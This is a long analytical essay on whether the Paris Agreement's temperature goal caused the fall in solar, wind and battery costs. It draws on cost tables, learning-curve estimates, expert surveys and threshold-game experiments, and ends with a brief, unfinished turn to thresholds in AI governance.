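Cheap technology may also have led to the climate promises, rather than the promises making technology cheap. A government can more easily pledge net zero once it expects the new power stations to cost less than the old ones.

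### Whether costs fell faster after Paris

If the Paris goal sped up progress in clean technology, its costs should have fallen faster after 2015 than before. The table uses Dardour and colleagues' world average costs of building, running and financing new projects, in 2025 dollars.

| Cost per MWh | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Yearly fall, 2010–2015 | Yearly fall, 2015–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
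| Solar power | $408 | $134 | $61 | $44 | 20% | 11% |
| Onshore wind | $114 | $76 | $41 | $33 | 8% | 8% |

The cost of solar power fell by 67% in the five years before Paris, then took ten years to fall by another 67%. The cost of wind power fell at the same average rate before and after Paris, but the later decline slowed from 12% a year up to 2020 to 4% a year since. The faster decline up to 2020 is the only sign of acceleration in the table, and many of the wind farms that opened in those years were planned before the agreement. The wind average also depends heavily on China, which built three-quarters of the new capacity in 2025 at $27 per MWh. Without China, the average for that year would be $51.

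Price data for solar panels alone go back much further. The next table is calculated from yearly figures in Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023), a spreadsheet of panel prices and total installed capacity.

| Solar panels | 1975–2015 | 2008–2015 | 2015–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in price per year | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| Time for total capacity to double | 2.1 years | 1.8 years | 3.1 years |
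| Fall in price per doubling | 24% | 38% | 33% |

Solar panel prices fell by 12% a year in the seven years after Paris, the same rate as in the forty years before it but half the 24% rate of the seven years before it. The 24% is somewhat inflated because a silicon shortage had kept prices high until 2008, as Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik explain in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018). The rate after Paris may be inflated too. The figures since 2010 are for panels sold in Europe, according to Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), and the EU enforced a minimum price for Chinese panels from 2013 to 2018.

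Prices then dropped by another two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, after Chinese companies built far more factories than the market needed. Including that drop raises the average fall since 2015 to about 20% a year. But prices had also fallen by about 20% a year in the nine years before Paris, so the decline didn't accelerate by this measure either.

Batteries have a similar history. Lithium-ion batteries became about 97% cheaper in the three decades after they first went on sale, according to *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021). That is roughly 11% a year. Most early buyers wanted camcorders, phones and laptops, and had no climate motive. Battery packs, mostly for vehicles, cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, adjusted for inflation, according to *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025). Those prices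 fell faster, by about 16% a year, most likely because of electric cars, which each need thousands of times as much battery as a phone. An average over those 15 years can't show whether anything changed in 2015.

Technology costs therefore show almost no break at the time of the Paris Agreement. However, they might not have been able to keep falling at the same pace without new buyers, because the learning curve means that costs fall as more units are made and sold.

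### How the learning curve works

The learning curve is the observation that a technology's cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative output doubles. Cumulative output means everything that manufacturers have ever made, not what they make in one year. Wright first described the pattern for aircraft, which became 20% cheaper with each doubling, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains. The standard formula, used for example in *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the world's electricity industry, is:

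cost = starting cost × (cumulative output ÷ starting output)^(−b)

The exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls. The percentage saved with each doubling is called the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

For a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) equals 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If cumulative output then grows tenfold, the cost falls to 10^(−0.32), or about 0.48, of what it was. Counting doublings gives the same answer, because a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings and 0.8^3.3 is about 0.48.

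After Paris, the world's solar capacity grew more than tenfold, from 224 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2015 to 2,393 GW at the end of 2025. The cost of solar electricity fell by two-thirds, somewhat more than a 20% learning rate would predict.

Each doubling of installed capacity requires twice as much buying as the one before. Doubling the world's solar capacity from its level in 2000 took 1.1 GW of new panels, whereas doubling it from today's level would take about 2,400 GW. An extra gigawatt therefore lowered costs much more in 2000 than it does now. *FTT:Power* also describes an avalanche effect. Once a technology is cheap enough to compete, more people buy it, which lowers its cost and attracts more buyers without the need for a subsidy.

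### Whether buying more really lowers costs

Estimates of the learning rate vary a lot. Kavlak and colleagues give about 20% for solar panels since the 1970s. Dardour and colleagues estimate 34% for the cost of building a whole solar farm and 25% for an onshore wind farm.

Their regional estimates of the learning rate for solar farms run from 15% in Brazil and 22% in China to 49% in Europe. Europe's rate is probably higher because it imports most of its panels, not because its builders learn twice as fast as China's. Its costs fall as Chinese factories expand, even when Europe installs few panels. Dividing a large fall in cost by a small number of doublings in local capacity gives a very high learning rate. The learning rate is evidently not a fixed property of a technology, and it can make one country's purchases appear to have produced savings that came from another country.

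In *Bending the learning curve*, Witajewski-Baltvilks raises the more general objection that causation may run the other way. If panels get cheaper for some unrelated reason, people will buy more of them, and the data will show low costs alongside high output, just as they would if buying had lowered the costs. Some other factor could also cause both.

Experience doesn't always lower costs, either. A workshop summary from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, lists cases in which costs rose as producers gained experience, including nuclear reactors in the United States and France. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out that in the simple curve, deployment accounts for the whole fall in cost, which hides several separate causes. Solar panels have become cheaper mainly through better designs, automation and bigger factories, and anyone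 in the world can buy them. The cost of the rest of a solar farm depends more on the skill of local installers, which a country can't simply import.

To separate the effect of buying on costs from the effect of time, researchers need a period in which people bought more for reasons unrelated to price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines American military production in the Second World War, when the armed forces ordered equipment because of the war, not because it had become cheap. Unit costs fell sharply, and the paper attributes about half of the fall to growing experience and half to progress that would have come anyway with time.

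If the same split holds for solar panels, a measured learning rate of 20% means that buying panels lowers their cost by only about 11% per doubling. A tenfold expansion would then lower costs by about 31%, not 52%. Wartime factories are an imperfect guide, because solar panels depend more on laboratory research and have had decades to improve. But the study is the best evidence that both sides are partly right, and that extra purchases lower costs by perhaps half as much as the simple learning curve implies.

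### What made solar panels cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation for the cost of a solar panel, using variables such as its efficiency, the price of silicon and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much the change in each variable had contributed to the fall in cost, from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

| Share of the fall in panel costs | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
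| --- | --- | --- |
| More efficient panels | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon in each wafer | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Fewer faulty panels | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% |

The researchers then grouped these changes by cause and attributed roughly 60% of the fall in costs up to 2001 to research. After that, larger factories and bulk buying became about as important as research. They attributed only about 7% to practice on the factory floor, the cause that the name "learning curve" suggests, and most of that came from workers and machines spoiling fewer panels.

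Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as subsidies for solar electricity, caused about 60% of the total fall in cost. They count all the savings from scale and practice, plus half of those from research, assuming that companies did half of the research because they expected to sell more panels. If private research had achieved nothing, the share would still be about a third. The estimate may be too high, because they attribute all the savings from market growth to policy, even though some early customers bought panels for remote radio masts and pocket calculators without a subsidy.

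Research mattered even more for batteries. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* attributes most of the fall in cost to public and private research, mainly in chemistry and materials, and less to larger factories. A temperature goal could encourage such research, but phone and laptop makers had their own reasons to pay for it.

These studies suggest that technology did not get cheaper by itself. Someone had to fund the research and buy the panels while they were still expensive. But Kavlak and colleagues' data end in 2012, when panels already cost 96% less than in 1980, so the policies behind that fall could not have been a response to the Paris goal.

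### Who paid for the early doublings

Solar capacity has doubled about 22 times since 1975, and nearly 19 of those doublings came before the end of 2015. Governments in several countries paid for many of them, for different reasons.

Public research came first. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States and Japan funded solar research to depend less on imported oil. According to the National Academies' summary, costs in Japan hardly fell during the years of basic research and dropped quickly only once applied research received substantial funding.

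Germany paid for much of the next stage. In 2000 it passed a law creating a feed-in tariff, which required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a high fixed price for twenty years and let them pass the cost on to their customers. By 2012 Germany had about a third of the world's solar panels, although it isn't a sunny country. World solar capacity grew from 1.1 GW to about 100 GW in those twelve years, doubling more than six times.

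The German law named climate protection among its aims, so it is evidence that climate policy can make a technology cheap. But the law doesn't support the case for the Paris goal, because it came 15 years before the Paris Agreement and was backed by Germany's binding national target under the Kyoto Protocol.

Chinese manufacturers expanded with help from state banks and local governments to supply Germany and similar markets. A typical panel factory worldwide could make about 13 megawatts of panels a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts by 2012. This growth in factory size was the largest single reason costs fell over those years. China introduced its own national feed-in tariff in 2011, partly because European governments were cutting their subsidies and Chinese factories needed new customers.

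Electric cars followed a similar path in China. The government named them a strategic industry in 2010, and in 2012 it set a target of five million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles by 2020. Made in China 2025, its industrial plan of May 2015, listed them among the industries in which China wanted to lead the world.

### Whether Paris kept the process going

Defenders of the goal can reply that targets themselves lower costs by prompting purchases, and that lower costs make the next target easier to adopt. Germany's experience shows that this feedback exists. To show that Paris sustained it, we would need evidence that after 2015 the goal led governments to plan and make purchases beyond their earlier plans, while the technology was still too expensive to sell on price alone.

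For solar power, this leaves about four years to examine. In 2015, solar electricity cost nearly twice as much as coal power does now, and it didn't fall below coal's current cost until 2019. Between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, world solar capacity slightly more than doubled, from 224 to 483 GW. China installed about half of the new panels.

China's solar plans hardly changed in those years. In November 2014 it set a goal of about 100 GW of solar power by 2020. Its new five-year solar plan, published a year after Paris, raised this to 105 GW. The country passed both figures in 2017 because its subsidies were generous and panels kept getting cheaper. In May 2018 the government abruptly cut the subsidies, which had become too expensive, and installations fell that year and the next. The government would have had less reason to cut them if it had been subsidizing solar mainly to meet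 the temperature goal.

The other large buyers were also following earlier decisions. Japan had introduced its feed-in tariff in 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear accident. India approved its target of 100 GW in June 2015, six months before the conference. The US tax credits came from the budget deal that Congress reached days after the Paris talks ended.

The preparations for Paris may still have made China and India more ambitious, as they may have with China's cap on coal. China announced its 2014 plan within days of its joint pledge with the United States, and India included its solar target in its first NDC. But both countries adopted these plans before the wording of the temperature goal was final, so the process of making pledges is a more likely influence than the goal itself.

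A rough calculation can start from the generous assumption that Paris caused half of the solar capacity installed from 2016 to 2018. Without it, the world would have had about 354 GW at the end of 2018 instead of 483. Solar power would then have cost about 11% more at a learning rate of 20%, or about 21% more at a rate of 34%. Costs were falling by about 12% a year, so this would have delayed the fall in costs by between nine months and a year and a half. The delay could have grown, because higher prices discourage other buyers, but it would have been shorter initially if purchases cause only half of the measured learning rate.

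China's later targets are slightly more promising evidence for the loop. In December 2020, at a UN summit marking the Paris Agreement's fifth anniversary, President Xi Jinping promised 1,200 GW of wind and solar power by 2030. The target was new and clearly linked to Paris, but it was not demanding. China already had about 530 GW and had added more than 100 GW that year, so it could have slowed down considerably and still met the target.

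The strongest case that Paris affected costs may rest on the factories that Chinese companies built after 2020. Dardour and colleagues attribute the two-thirds drop in panel prices between 2022 and 2024 mainly to this expansion. Total solar capacity less than doubled in those two years, so a 20% learning rate would explain a fall of less than 20%. Companies build factories when they expect customers, and in 2020 and 2021 governments covering most of the world economy promised net zero. If manufacturers expected those promises to create demand, the goal helped make panels cheaper, even where governments later did little to keep them.

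The factory boom has other explanations. Europe's gas crisis raised demand for panels in 2022, and Chinese local governments offered cheap land and loans to attract factories. Some of the price drop was also temporary, because companies were selling panels close to or below cost, and prices rose again in early 2026. Researchers could test for the loop by reading what the manufacturers told investors and banks when they raised money. If the manufacturers' sales forecasts relied on net-zero pledges, that would be direct evidence for the loop and stronger than anything in the cost figures.

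### Industries without a cheap alternative

A temperature goal applies equally to carbon dioxide from every source. If the goal changed behaviour without cheap technology, emissions should also have fallen in industries where the clean option is still expensive.

Nearly all the growth in renewable power has come from the technologies that became cheap. Of the 582 GW of renewable capacity that the world added in 2024, solar provided 452 GW and wind 114 GW, while hydropower, geothermal, bioenergy and concentrated solar power together provided about 15 GW, according to Dardour and colleagues. The goal gives governments as much reason to build geothermal plants as solar farms. But since 2010 solar power has become 89% cheaper, while geothermal power has become about 50% more expensive.

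Cars are a more mixed case. In China, battery packs cost $84 per kilowatt-hour, and electric cars already cost no more than petrol cars in almost every size class, McKerracher reports. In Europe, batteries cost 56% more and electric cars are still more expensive than petrol cars, yet people have bought millions of electric cars. This shows that regulation can spread a technology before it is cheap. However, electric cars' share of new sales in the EU first jumped in 2020, when carmakers had to start meeting an emissions limit that the EU had set in 2009, six years before the Paris Agreement.

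Steel, cement and aviation have changed much less. Blast furnaces that burn coal still make about 70% of the world's steel. Carbon dioxide emissions per tonne of cement have hardly fallen since 2015. Cleaner fuels made up less than 1% of the jet fuel airlines used in 2025. The IEA's comparison with its pre-Paris forecast fits this pattern, since solar, wind and electric cars account for about four-fifths of the improvement.

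There are exceptions. Three Swedish companies began a project to make steel with hydrogen in 2016, and a Norwegian cement plant started capturing part of its carbon dioxide in 2025, with the government paying most of the cost. Such projects are better evidence of the goal's influence than a new solar farm in China, but they are tiny. The Norwegian plant captures about 400,000 tonnes a year, while the world's cement industry emits more than two billion.

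The comparison between industries may understate the goal's effect. A modest effect would appear first where clean technology is nearly competitive, so the lack of change in steel doesn't prove that the goal had no effect. Steelworks also last for decades, and emissions from international flights mostly fall outside the NDCs.

But high costs alone don't explain why governments neglected these industries. In 2015, solar electricity cost about $60 per MWh more than coal power costs today. A coal plant emits almost a tonne of carbon dioxide per MWh, so replacing coal with solar cost somewhat more than $60 per tonne avoided. Governments paid that for many gigawatts of solar power. Suppose clean steel costs $150 more per tonne than ordinary steel and avoids 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That works out to $100 per tonne avoided, which is higher but not drastically so.

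One difference is that governments expected solar power to become cheaper and wanted the factories that make solar panels. Another is foreign competition. A country that makes its steel more expensive may lose customers to one that doesn't, while most electricity is used in the country that generates it. A shared temperature goal can't solve this prisoners' dilemma, because each country still gains by keeping its own steel cheaper.

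Cement is the best test because no cheap clean substitute has appeared and nearly every NDC covers its emissions. Foreign competition is also weak, since cement is heavy and cheap and most countries make their own. If the temperature goal could cut emissions on its own, emissions per tonne of cement should have fallen since 2015, but they have barely changed.

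## Whether the temperature number mattered, apart from the rest of the treaty

The cement industry's record suggests that a temperature goal can't do much on its own. The Paris goal may still have made the rest of the treaty work better, for example by giving governments a standard for their pledges. This is hard to test because governments adopted the number, the pledges and the reviews in one document. Experts believe the treaty led to stronger policies, but their answers mostly concern the treaty as a whole. In laboratory games, groups usually cooperate when they know the exact point where a danger begins, and usually fail to when they know it only roughly. The Paris number doesn't mark such an exact point.

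### What was new in 2015

Governments had endorsed the 2°C limit before the Paris conference. The Copenhagen Accord recognised it in 2009, and a year later in Cancún governments reaffirmed it and added that they might need to tighten it to 1.5°C (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014, *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*). National pledges also predated Paris. Copenhagen had invited countries to write their own targets, which fell far short of what 2°C required, according to *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016).

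The Paris conference put 1.5°C into a treaty, drew pledges from nearly every country and set up a regular cycle of renewal and review. Each of these could have caused different changes.

| Element | When it arrived | What it could explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2°C limit | 2009–2010 | Changes that began around 2010 and continued after Paris |
| 1.5°C limit | Mentioned in 2010, in the treaty from 2015 | Net-zero dates around 2050 |
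| National pledges | 2009, from nearly all countries by 2015 | Targets in countries that had none before |
| Renewal and review | 2015 | Targets that tighten around 2020 and 2025 |

If the 2°C limit had an effect, part of it came before Paris. A ministry that took the limit seriously in 2010 had five years to act on it before the treaty, and comparisons with forecasts made in 2015 miss anything it did in that time. Pielke found no acceleration after Paris, but that is consistent with both the limit having mattered throughout and its never having mattered.

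The temperature goal's best-documented effect is the 2050 date in many net-zero pledges, which comes from the 1.5°C limit. Nearly every country was making a pledge, which better explains targets that came before the final wording on temperature, such as India's for solar power. Share prices can't show whether investors reacted to the 1.5°C figure or to the unanimous agreement, because investors learned of both on the same weekend.

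### A world without Paris, as experts imagine it

The OECD's survey is the most direct attempt to describe what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. It received 70 government responses and 178 from other experts, mostly academics. Respondents rated how far they agreed that climate policies were stringent, first in the real world and then in a world without the agreement. Government respondents judged their own country, and the other experts judged the whole world.

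The OECD turned each answer into a score, from 0% for "strongly disagree" to 100% for "strongly agree", and averaged the scores. A result of 70% means the average answer was between "somewhat agree" (60%) and "agree" (80%), not that 70% of respondents agreed.

| Average agreement that policies are stringent | 2015 | 2024, with Paris | 2024, without Paris | 2040, with Paris | 2040, without Paris |
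| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government respondents | 46% | 70% | 41% | 83% | 51% |
| Other experts | 36% | 52% | 32% | 70% | 45% |

The gap for 2024 is 29 points among government respondents and 20 among other experts. Both groups thought that without the agreement, policies would have been slightly weaker in 2024 than in 2015. Most of the gap depends on this belief, at least among the other experts. They also rated the year 2000, at 21%, and their score rose by about one point a year from then to 2015. At that pace it would have reached 45% in 2024, which means Paris would have added about 7 points rather than the full 20.

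The same experts were less positive about how much priority governments give to climate change. They scored it at 35% for 2000, 63% for 2015 and only 65% for 2024, when the earlier trend would have taken it to 79%. The OECD concludes that, in these experts' view, the agreement mainly kept climate policy from losing attention. That could be true, since governments also had a pandemic and a war to deal with, but it rests on the experts' guess that the score would have dropped to 45% without the agreement.

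In a separate set of questions, the OECD asked respondents to imagine that the Kyoto Protocol had remained the main climate treaty. Both groups thought that Paris had done more to raise ambition and strengthen laws than Kyoto would have, but they were slightly less confident that it had sped up cuts in emissions.

The OECD also asked how countries would close the gap between their emissions and their pledges. Respondents divided 100 points among seven ways of doing so, and gave only about 12 to technological progress without policy support. They gave nearly two-thirds to carbon prices and other market instruments, regulation, and support for innovation. This counts against the idea that cheap technology alone will close the gap. But the question was about future cuts, so the answers can't show what caused past ones, and governments can adopt all of these policies without a treaty.

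### Why the survey is weak evidence about the number

The OECD reached governments mainly through their OECD delegations, and most governments sent official answers. Ministries have an obvious reason to rate their own policies generously. Of the government respondents, 54% clearly agreed that their country's policies were stringent, while fewer than 20% of the other experts said the same of policies worldwide. Although the two groups answered different questions, the difference is large.

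Hindsight is another problem. Respondents knew that solar power had boomed and that forecasts of warming had fallen, and people easily credit a famous event with what followed. To answer well, they would have had to imagine ten years of politics without the treaty but with the same fall in solar prices. Many also work on the agreement or study it, so they aren't neutral judges. The OECD itself hoped that clear evidence of the treaty's impact would reinforce its credibility.

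The OECD tried to reduce some of these problems by giving more weight to experienced respondents, which didn't change the main results. But it had no known answer to check anyone's judgement against.

The survey provides even less evidence about the temperature number, because the temperature goal was not among the features respondents rated. They gave average scores of 61 to 73% to the rule that each pledge should go further than the last, and 63 to 73% to peer pressure. They were most confident (72 to 83%) that Paris had increased the number of countries taking substantial action.

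### What other experts expected

Sandalow, Benes and Augustin surveyed 278 people just before and after the Paris conference, so the answers are largely free of hindsight. They asked the respondents, mostly investors and energy specialists in the United States and Britain, what would increase climate finance. National policies came first, such as support for renewable power and an end to fossil fuel subsidies. Features of the agreement came second, including a long-term temperature goal as a credible anchor for expectations, according to the OECD's review of earlier surveys. The respondents therefore saw some value in the temperature goal, but they cared more about what each government would do at home.

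Later surveys suggest that few experts expect governments to meet the goal. In a 2024 study by Wynes and colleagues, 86% of 211 IPCC report authors expected more than 2°C of warming by 2100. Their median estimate was 2.7°C, the same as the Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies. This weakens the case that the number works as a focal point, which requires people to expect others to act on it. But the respondents were climate scientists, not the people who build power stations. Investors could also expect governments to miss the goal but still do more because of it.

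Two larger surveys point to domestic politics. Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg asked 829 negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries about national pledges. The experts considered the boldest pledges the most credible, especially in Europe, and the quality of a country's institutions predicted credibility better than its wealth did. Kornek and colleagues surveyed 917 experts, who named opposition from special interest groups as the largest obstacle to staying below 2°C. A clearer temperature limit would do little to weaken that opposition or improve a country's institutions.

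Unlike the expert surveys, Tingley and Tomz's experiment randomly assigned Americans different descriptions of whether the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and what its policies would cost. People supported climate policies more when told the country had joined, by 14 to 29 percentage points, but only if the costs were moderate. Very ambitious pledges reduced enthusiasm. This is evidence that membership can increase support, at least as people report it in a survey. It also suggests that a stricter goal could lose support if it leads to more expensive pledges.

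### Games with an exact danger and a vague one

Laboratory games can test the effect of a number apart from the rest of an agreement, because researchers decide what each group knows. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students in Germany to play in groups of ten. Each player could put up to 20 poker chips into a common pot. Ten chips cost €0.10 each and represented ordinary emission cuts. The other ten cost €1 each and represented removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the pot held too few chips, each player lost €15.

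Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number at the end. Before contributing, all players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but they could ignore both. The researchers didn't tell them that the game was about the climate.

When the threshold is known and nine players have put in 15 chips each, the tenth gains by spending €6 to put in another 15, because this saves everyone from the loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the pot already holds 100, an extra €1 chip lowers the risk by only one percentage point. The player who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk, plus the usual €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The ten players together gain €2, so the group faces a prisoners' dilemma.

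*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), a follow-up with 500 students, varied how vague the threshold was. The second column of the table follows from the payoffs.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Gain to a player from one more €1 chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the deciding chip | 8 of 10 |
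| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | none |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | none |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | none |

Cooperation broke down once an extra chip was worth less to the buyer than it cost. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. All ten groups avoided the loss when it could be anything from €10 to €20 but the threshold was exactly 150.

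Players proposed more but contributed less when the threshold was vague. With a range of 100 to 200, the average proposal was 166 chips, the average contribution was 77, and 82% of players gave less than they had pledged. With an exact threshold, the average proposal was 152 chips, the average contribution was 151, and only 2% of players gave less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg think the climate negotiations resemble the first case, because governments agree on a strict collective goal and then pledge too little to meet it.

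Groups did contribute more when the threshold was vague than when there was none, averaging 77 chips for the range of 100 to 200 and 49 without a threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* takes this as a sign that framing the negotiations around avoiding "dangerous" change helped. But only the players facing a threshold had €15 at stake, so the larger stakes may explain the difference. Governments didn't create the danger of climate change by naming 2°C, and no one compared groups that faced the same danger with and without a named limit.

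The three papers also report identical results for the exact threshold and for the range of 100 to 200, so they probably draw on the same groups. The difference between exact and vague thresholds is still large enough to take seriously, but the papers are not three independent confirmations of it.

In these games, players with a vague threshold proposed a target to each other, and most then ignored it. The Paris number resembles that target rather than an exact threshold, because nothing happens at precisely 1.5 or 2°C that would punish governments for going over.

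### Adding a target and a review

The 2016 experiment resembles the treaty more closely because every group had an official target. Barrett and Dannenberg put 195 students into groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones, at the same prices as before. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero only if everyone contributed all their chips. Each group's target was the median of its players' proposals. Players then pledged and contributed in two stages.

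Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded each other on the German school scale, either before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Reviews clearly raised targets in two of the three versions, but contributions changed less. Groups that knew they would receive grades at the end contributed the most. They gave 19% more than groups without a review, which lowered the average risk of the loss from 84% to 62%. That would be a valuable improvement, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

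Groups that chose the highest possible target, 100 chips, contributed 70 on average, compared with 59 for groups with lower targets. The groups chose their own targets, so the ones that aimed highest may have been more cooperative from the start. Once Barrett and Dannenberg controlled for pledges and for what players expected from each other, the target had no clear link with contributions. It seems to have mattered only because players with a higher target pledged more, and those pledges led others to expect more. Each extra chip pledged went with only about a third of an extra chip contributed.

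One or two players could undo the effect of an ambitious target. In the six least successful groups, an average of 1.7 of the five players gave almost nothing beyond their cheap chips in the first stage, and other players then gave less too. The 11 most successful groups had only one such player in total.

### Whether a stricter number helps even when groups miss it

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested two thresholds that stand loosely for 2°C and 1.5°C. They recruited 750 people online and put them into groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and could give up to four in each of ten rounds. The easier threshold was 100 tokens, half of the group's total, and the harder one was 150, or three-quarters. If a group missed its threshold, its players lost 90% of what they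 had kept.

All the groups that knew the threshold was 100 reached it, but only 64% of those that knew it was 150 did. So knowing the exact threshold is not always enough when reaching it takes a lot of effort. When the threshold was uncertain but averaged 150, only 28% of groups gave at least 150.

The results favour a strict goal more when groups are judged by whether they reached the easier level of 100 tokens. Nearly all groups facing the harder threshold gave at least that much, whether the threshold was certain or uncertain, compared with only 80% of groups whose threshold was uncertain but averaged 100. Groups often missed the harder threshold but still passed the easier one. If governments behave the same way, aiming for 1.5°C could make warming more likely to stay below 2°C, even if it passes 1.5°C.

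The experiment also imitated the arrival of bad news. Halfway through, some groups learned that their threshold was between 145 and 155 tokens, not between 50 and 150 as they had thought. All of these groups gave at least 100 tokens in the end, but only 36% reached 150. They had given too little in the first half to catch up easily.

In this game, though, players with the harder threshold did need more tokens to keep their money, whereas adding 1.5°C to the treaty did not bring the danger any closer. The result shows that people give more when the danger is closer, so it supports a stricter goal only if the goal convinces governments that the danger is closer.

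### How far the games apply to governments

The direction of these results is more useful than their size. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that the game's tokens are hard to match to the real cost of staying below 2°C, and its range of thresholds to the real uncertainty. The students also decided alone in a few minutes, whereas a government has to persuade voters and industries to pay. Most players had equal resources and could see exactly what everyone else had given. Countries differ enormously in wealth, and their pledges use different base years and measures, which makes it hard to tell who is doing their share.

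Some of these differences make cooperation harder for governments than for students. There are nearly 200 governments, and factories can move from a country that cuts emissions to one that doesn't. Other differences make it easier. Governments meet every year, can reward or punish each other through trade or aid, and can respond to what others do over decades. Solar power also became cheaper as people bought more of it, whereas the price of poker chips never changed.

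Another experiment, by Schmidt and Ockenfels, suggests that negotiators may have chosen the wrong kind of number. According to the OECD, they argue that a single commitment for everyone, such as a minimum carbon price, could lead to more ambitious cooperation than separate national pledges. Each country can set its own carbon price and match it to what others do, which it can't do with a temperature.

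### As 1.5°C slipped away

In November 2025 UNEP said staying below 1.5°C was still technically possible but very unlikely. Emissions would have had to fall by about 55% by 2035, while governments had promised cuts of 12 to 15%. UNEP expected long-term average warming to pass 1.5°C within ten years, at least temporarily. Anne Olhoff, a lead author of UNEP's report, told reporters that deep cuts could delay this, "but we can no longer totally avoid it", RTÉ reported.

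In its first report on overshoot, published in September 2026, UNEP said it expected warming to exceed 1.5°C "in the next few years", according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next few years’* (2026). Health Policy Watch reported that the only path that would have kept the world within its remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C required global carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero by 2031.

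In October 2026 UNEP declared that the chance of holding warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot was gone. It also changed the path it uses to measure governments' pledges. The new path has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning warming to 1.5°C or lower by 2100. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) explains that this path keeps overshoot as small and short as is feasible and sustainable.

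This change shrank the measured emissions gap by more than a third without any government promising more. If governments carry out all their pledges, including those that depend on foreign help, emissions in 2035 will be 16 Gt above the new path, compared with 25 Gt above the old one, according to the UNEP summary that Desdemona Despair reposted. UNEP had good reason to drop the old path, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020.

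### The goal persisting or yielding

According to Fortune (2026), UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that "1.5 target is still the goal" but that the world now has to approach it from above. UNEP also considers the new path consistent with the treaty, because warming would stay well below 2°C and then return to 1.5°C. The World Resources Institute's *Statement* (2026) also stresses that temperatures can still come back down.

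The new path is also far stricter than anything governments have promised. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while full implementation of the latest NDCs would cut them by 11 to 15%. The gap would be close to zero if UNEP had adjusted the goal to suit governments. UNEP also kept 1.5°C as the level to return to, rather than making 1.7 or 1.8°C the new goal.

The same change also supports the argument that the goal has given way. A limit that people plan to exceed and come back to is weaker than one they plan never to cross. Bringing the temperature back down would be left mostly to governments in the second half of the century, with only about even odds of success. They would have to remove more carbon dioxide than the world emits. Each tenth of a degree of cooling would take roughly 200 Gt of removals, or five years of today's emissions, unless methane cuts provided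 some of the cooling. If governments miss the new path too, UNEP may have to draw up another with a higher peak. Schelling described much the same problem for a negotiator who gives up a round number.

The message was inconsistent even within the UN. On the day of the October report, the UN's information centre for Western Europe said in a headline that the 1.5°C goal was "no longer viable" (UNRIC's *Climate* (2026)). Climate Analytics, a research institute, had already warned in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that UNEP's September report could encourage apathy, partly because it hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels.

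There is some evidence that public support can survive missed climate goals. The OECD reports that Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer ran survey experiments with more than 6,000 people in the United States and China, and found that news of other countries missing their climate goals didn't reduce support for international agreements. But they tested broken national commitments, and people may react differently if the whole world passes a famous limit.

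Both readings are partly right. UNEP still judges governments' actions against 1.5°C, but in practice the ceiling on warming is now the 2°C limit that governments had already endorsed by 2010. Net-zero dates are the clearest effect 1.5°C has had so far, so they should show whether it still influences governments. It does if governments keep 2050 and start paying for carbon removal, but it has probably lost much of its influence if they move the date to 2060 or 2070 and cite the inevitable overshoot as the reason.

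## What this implies for a shared threshold in AI governance

Some AI thresholds set requirements for individual developers, which the Paris temperature goal never did for countries. Companies have added safeguards when they reached thresholds they set for themselves, but they have also loosened the rules attached to those thresholds. No AI threshold applies worldwide. The threshold with the strongest legal backing is based on how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

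### The thresholds in use and under discussion

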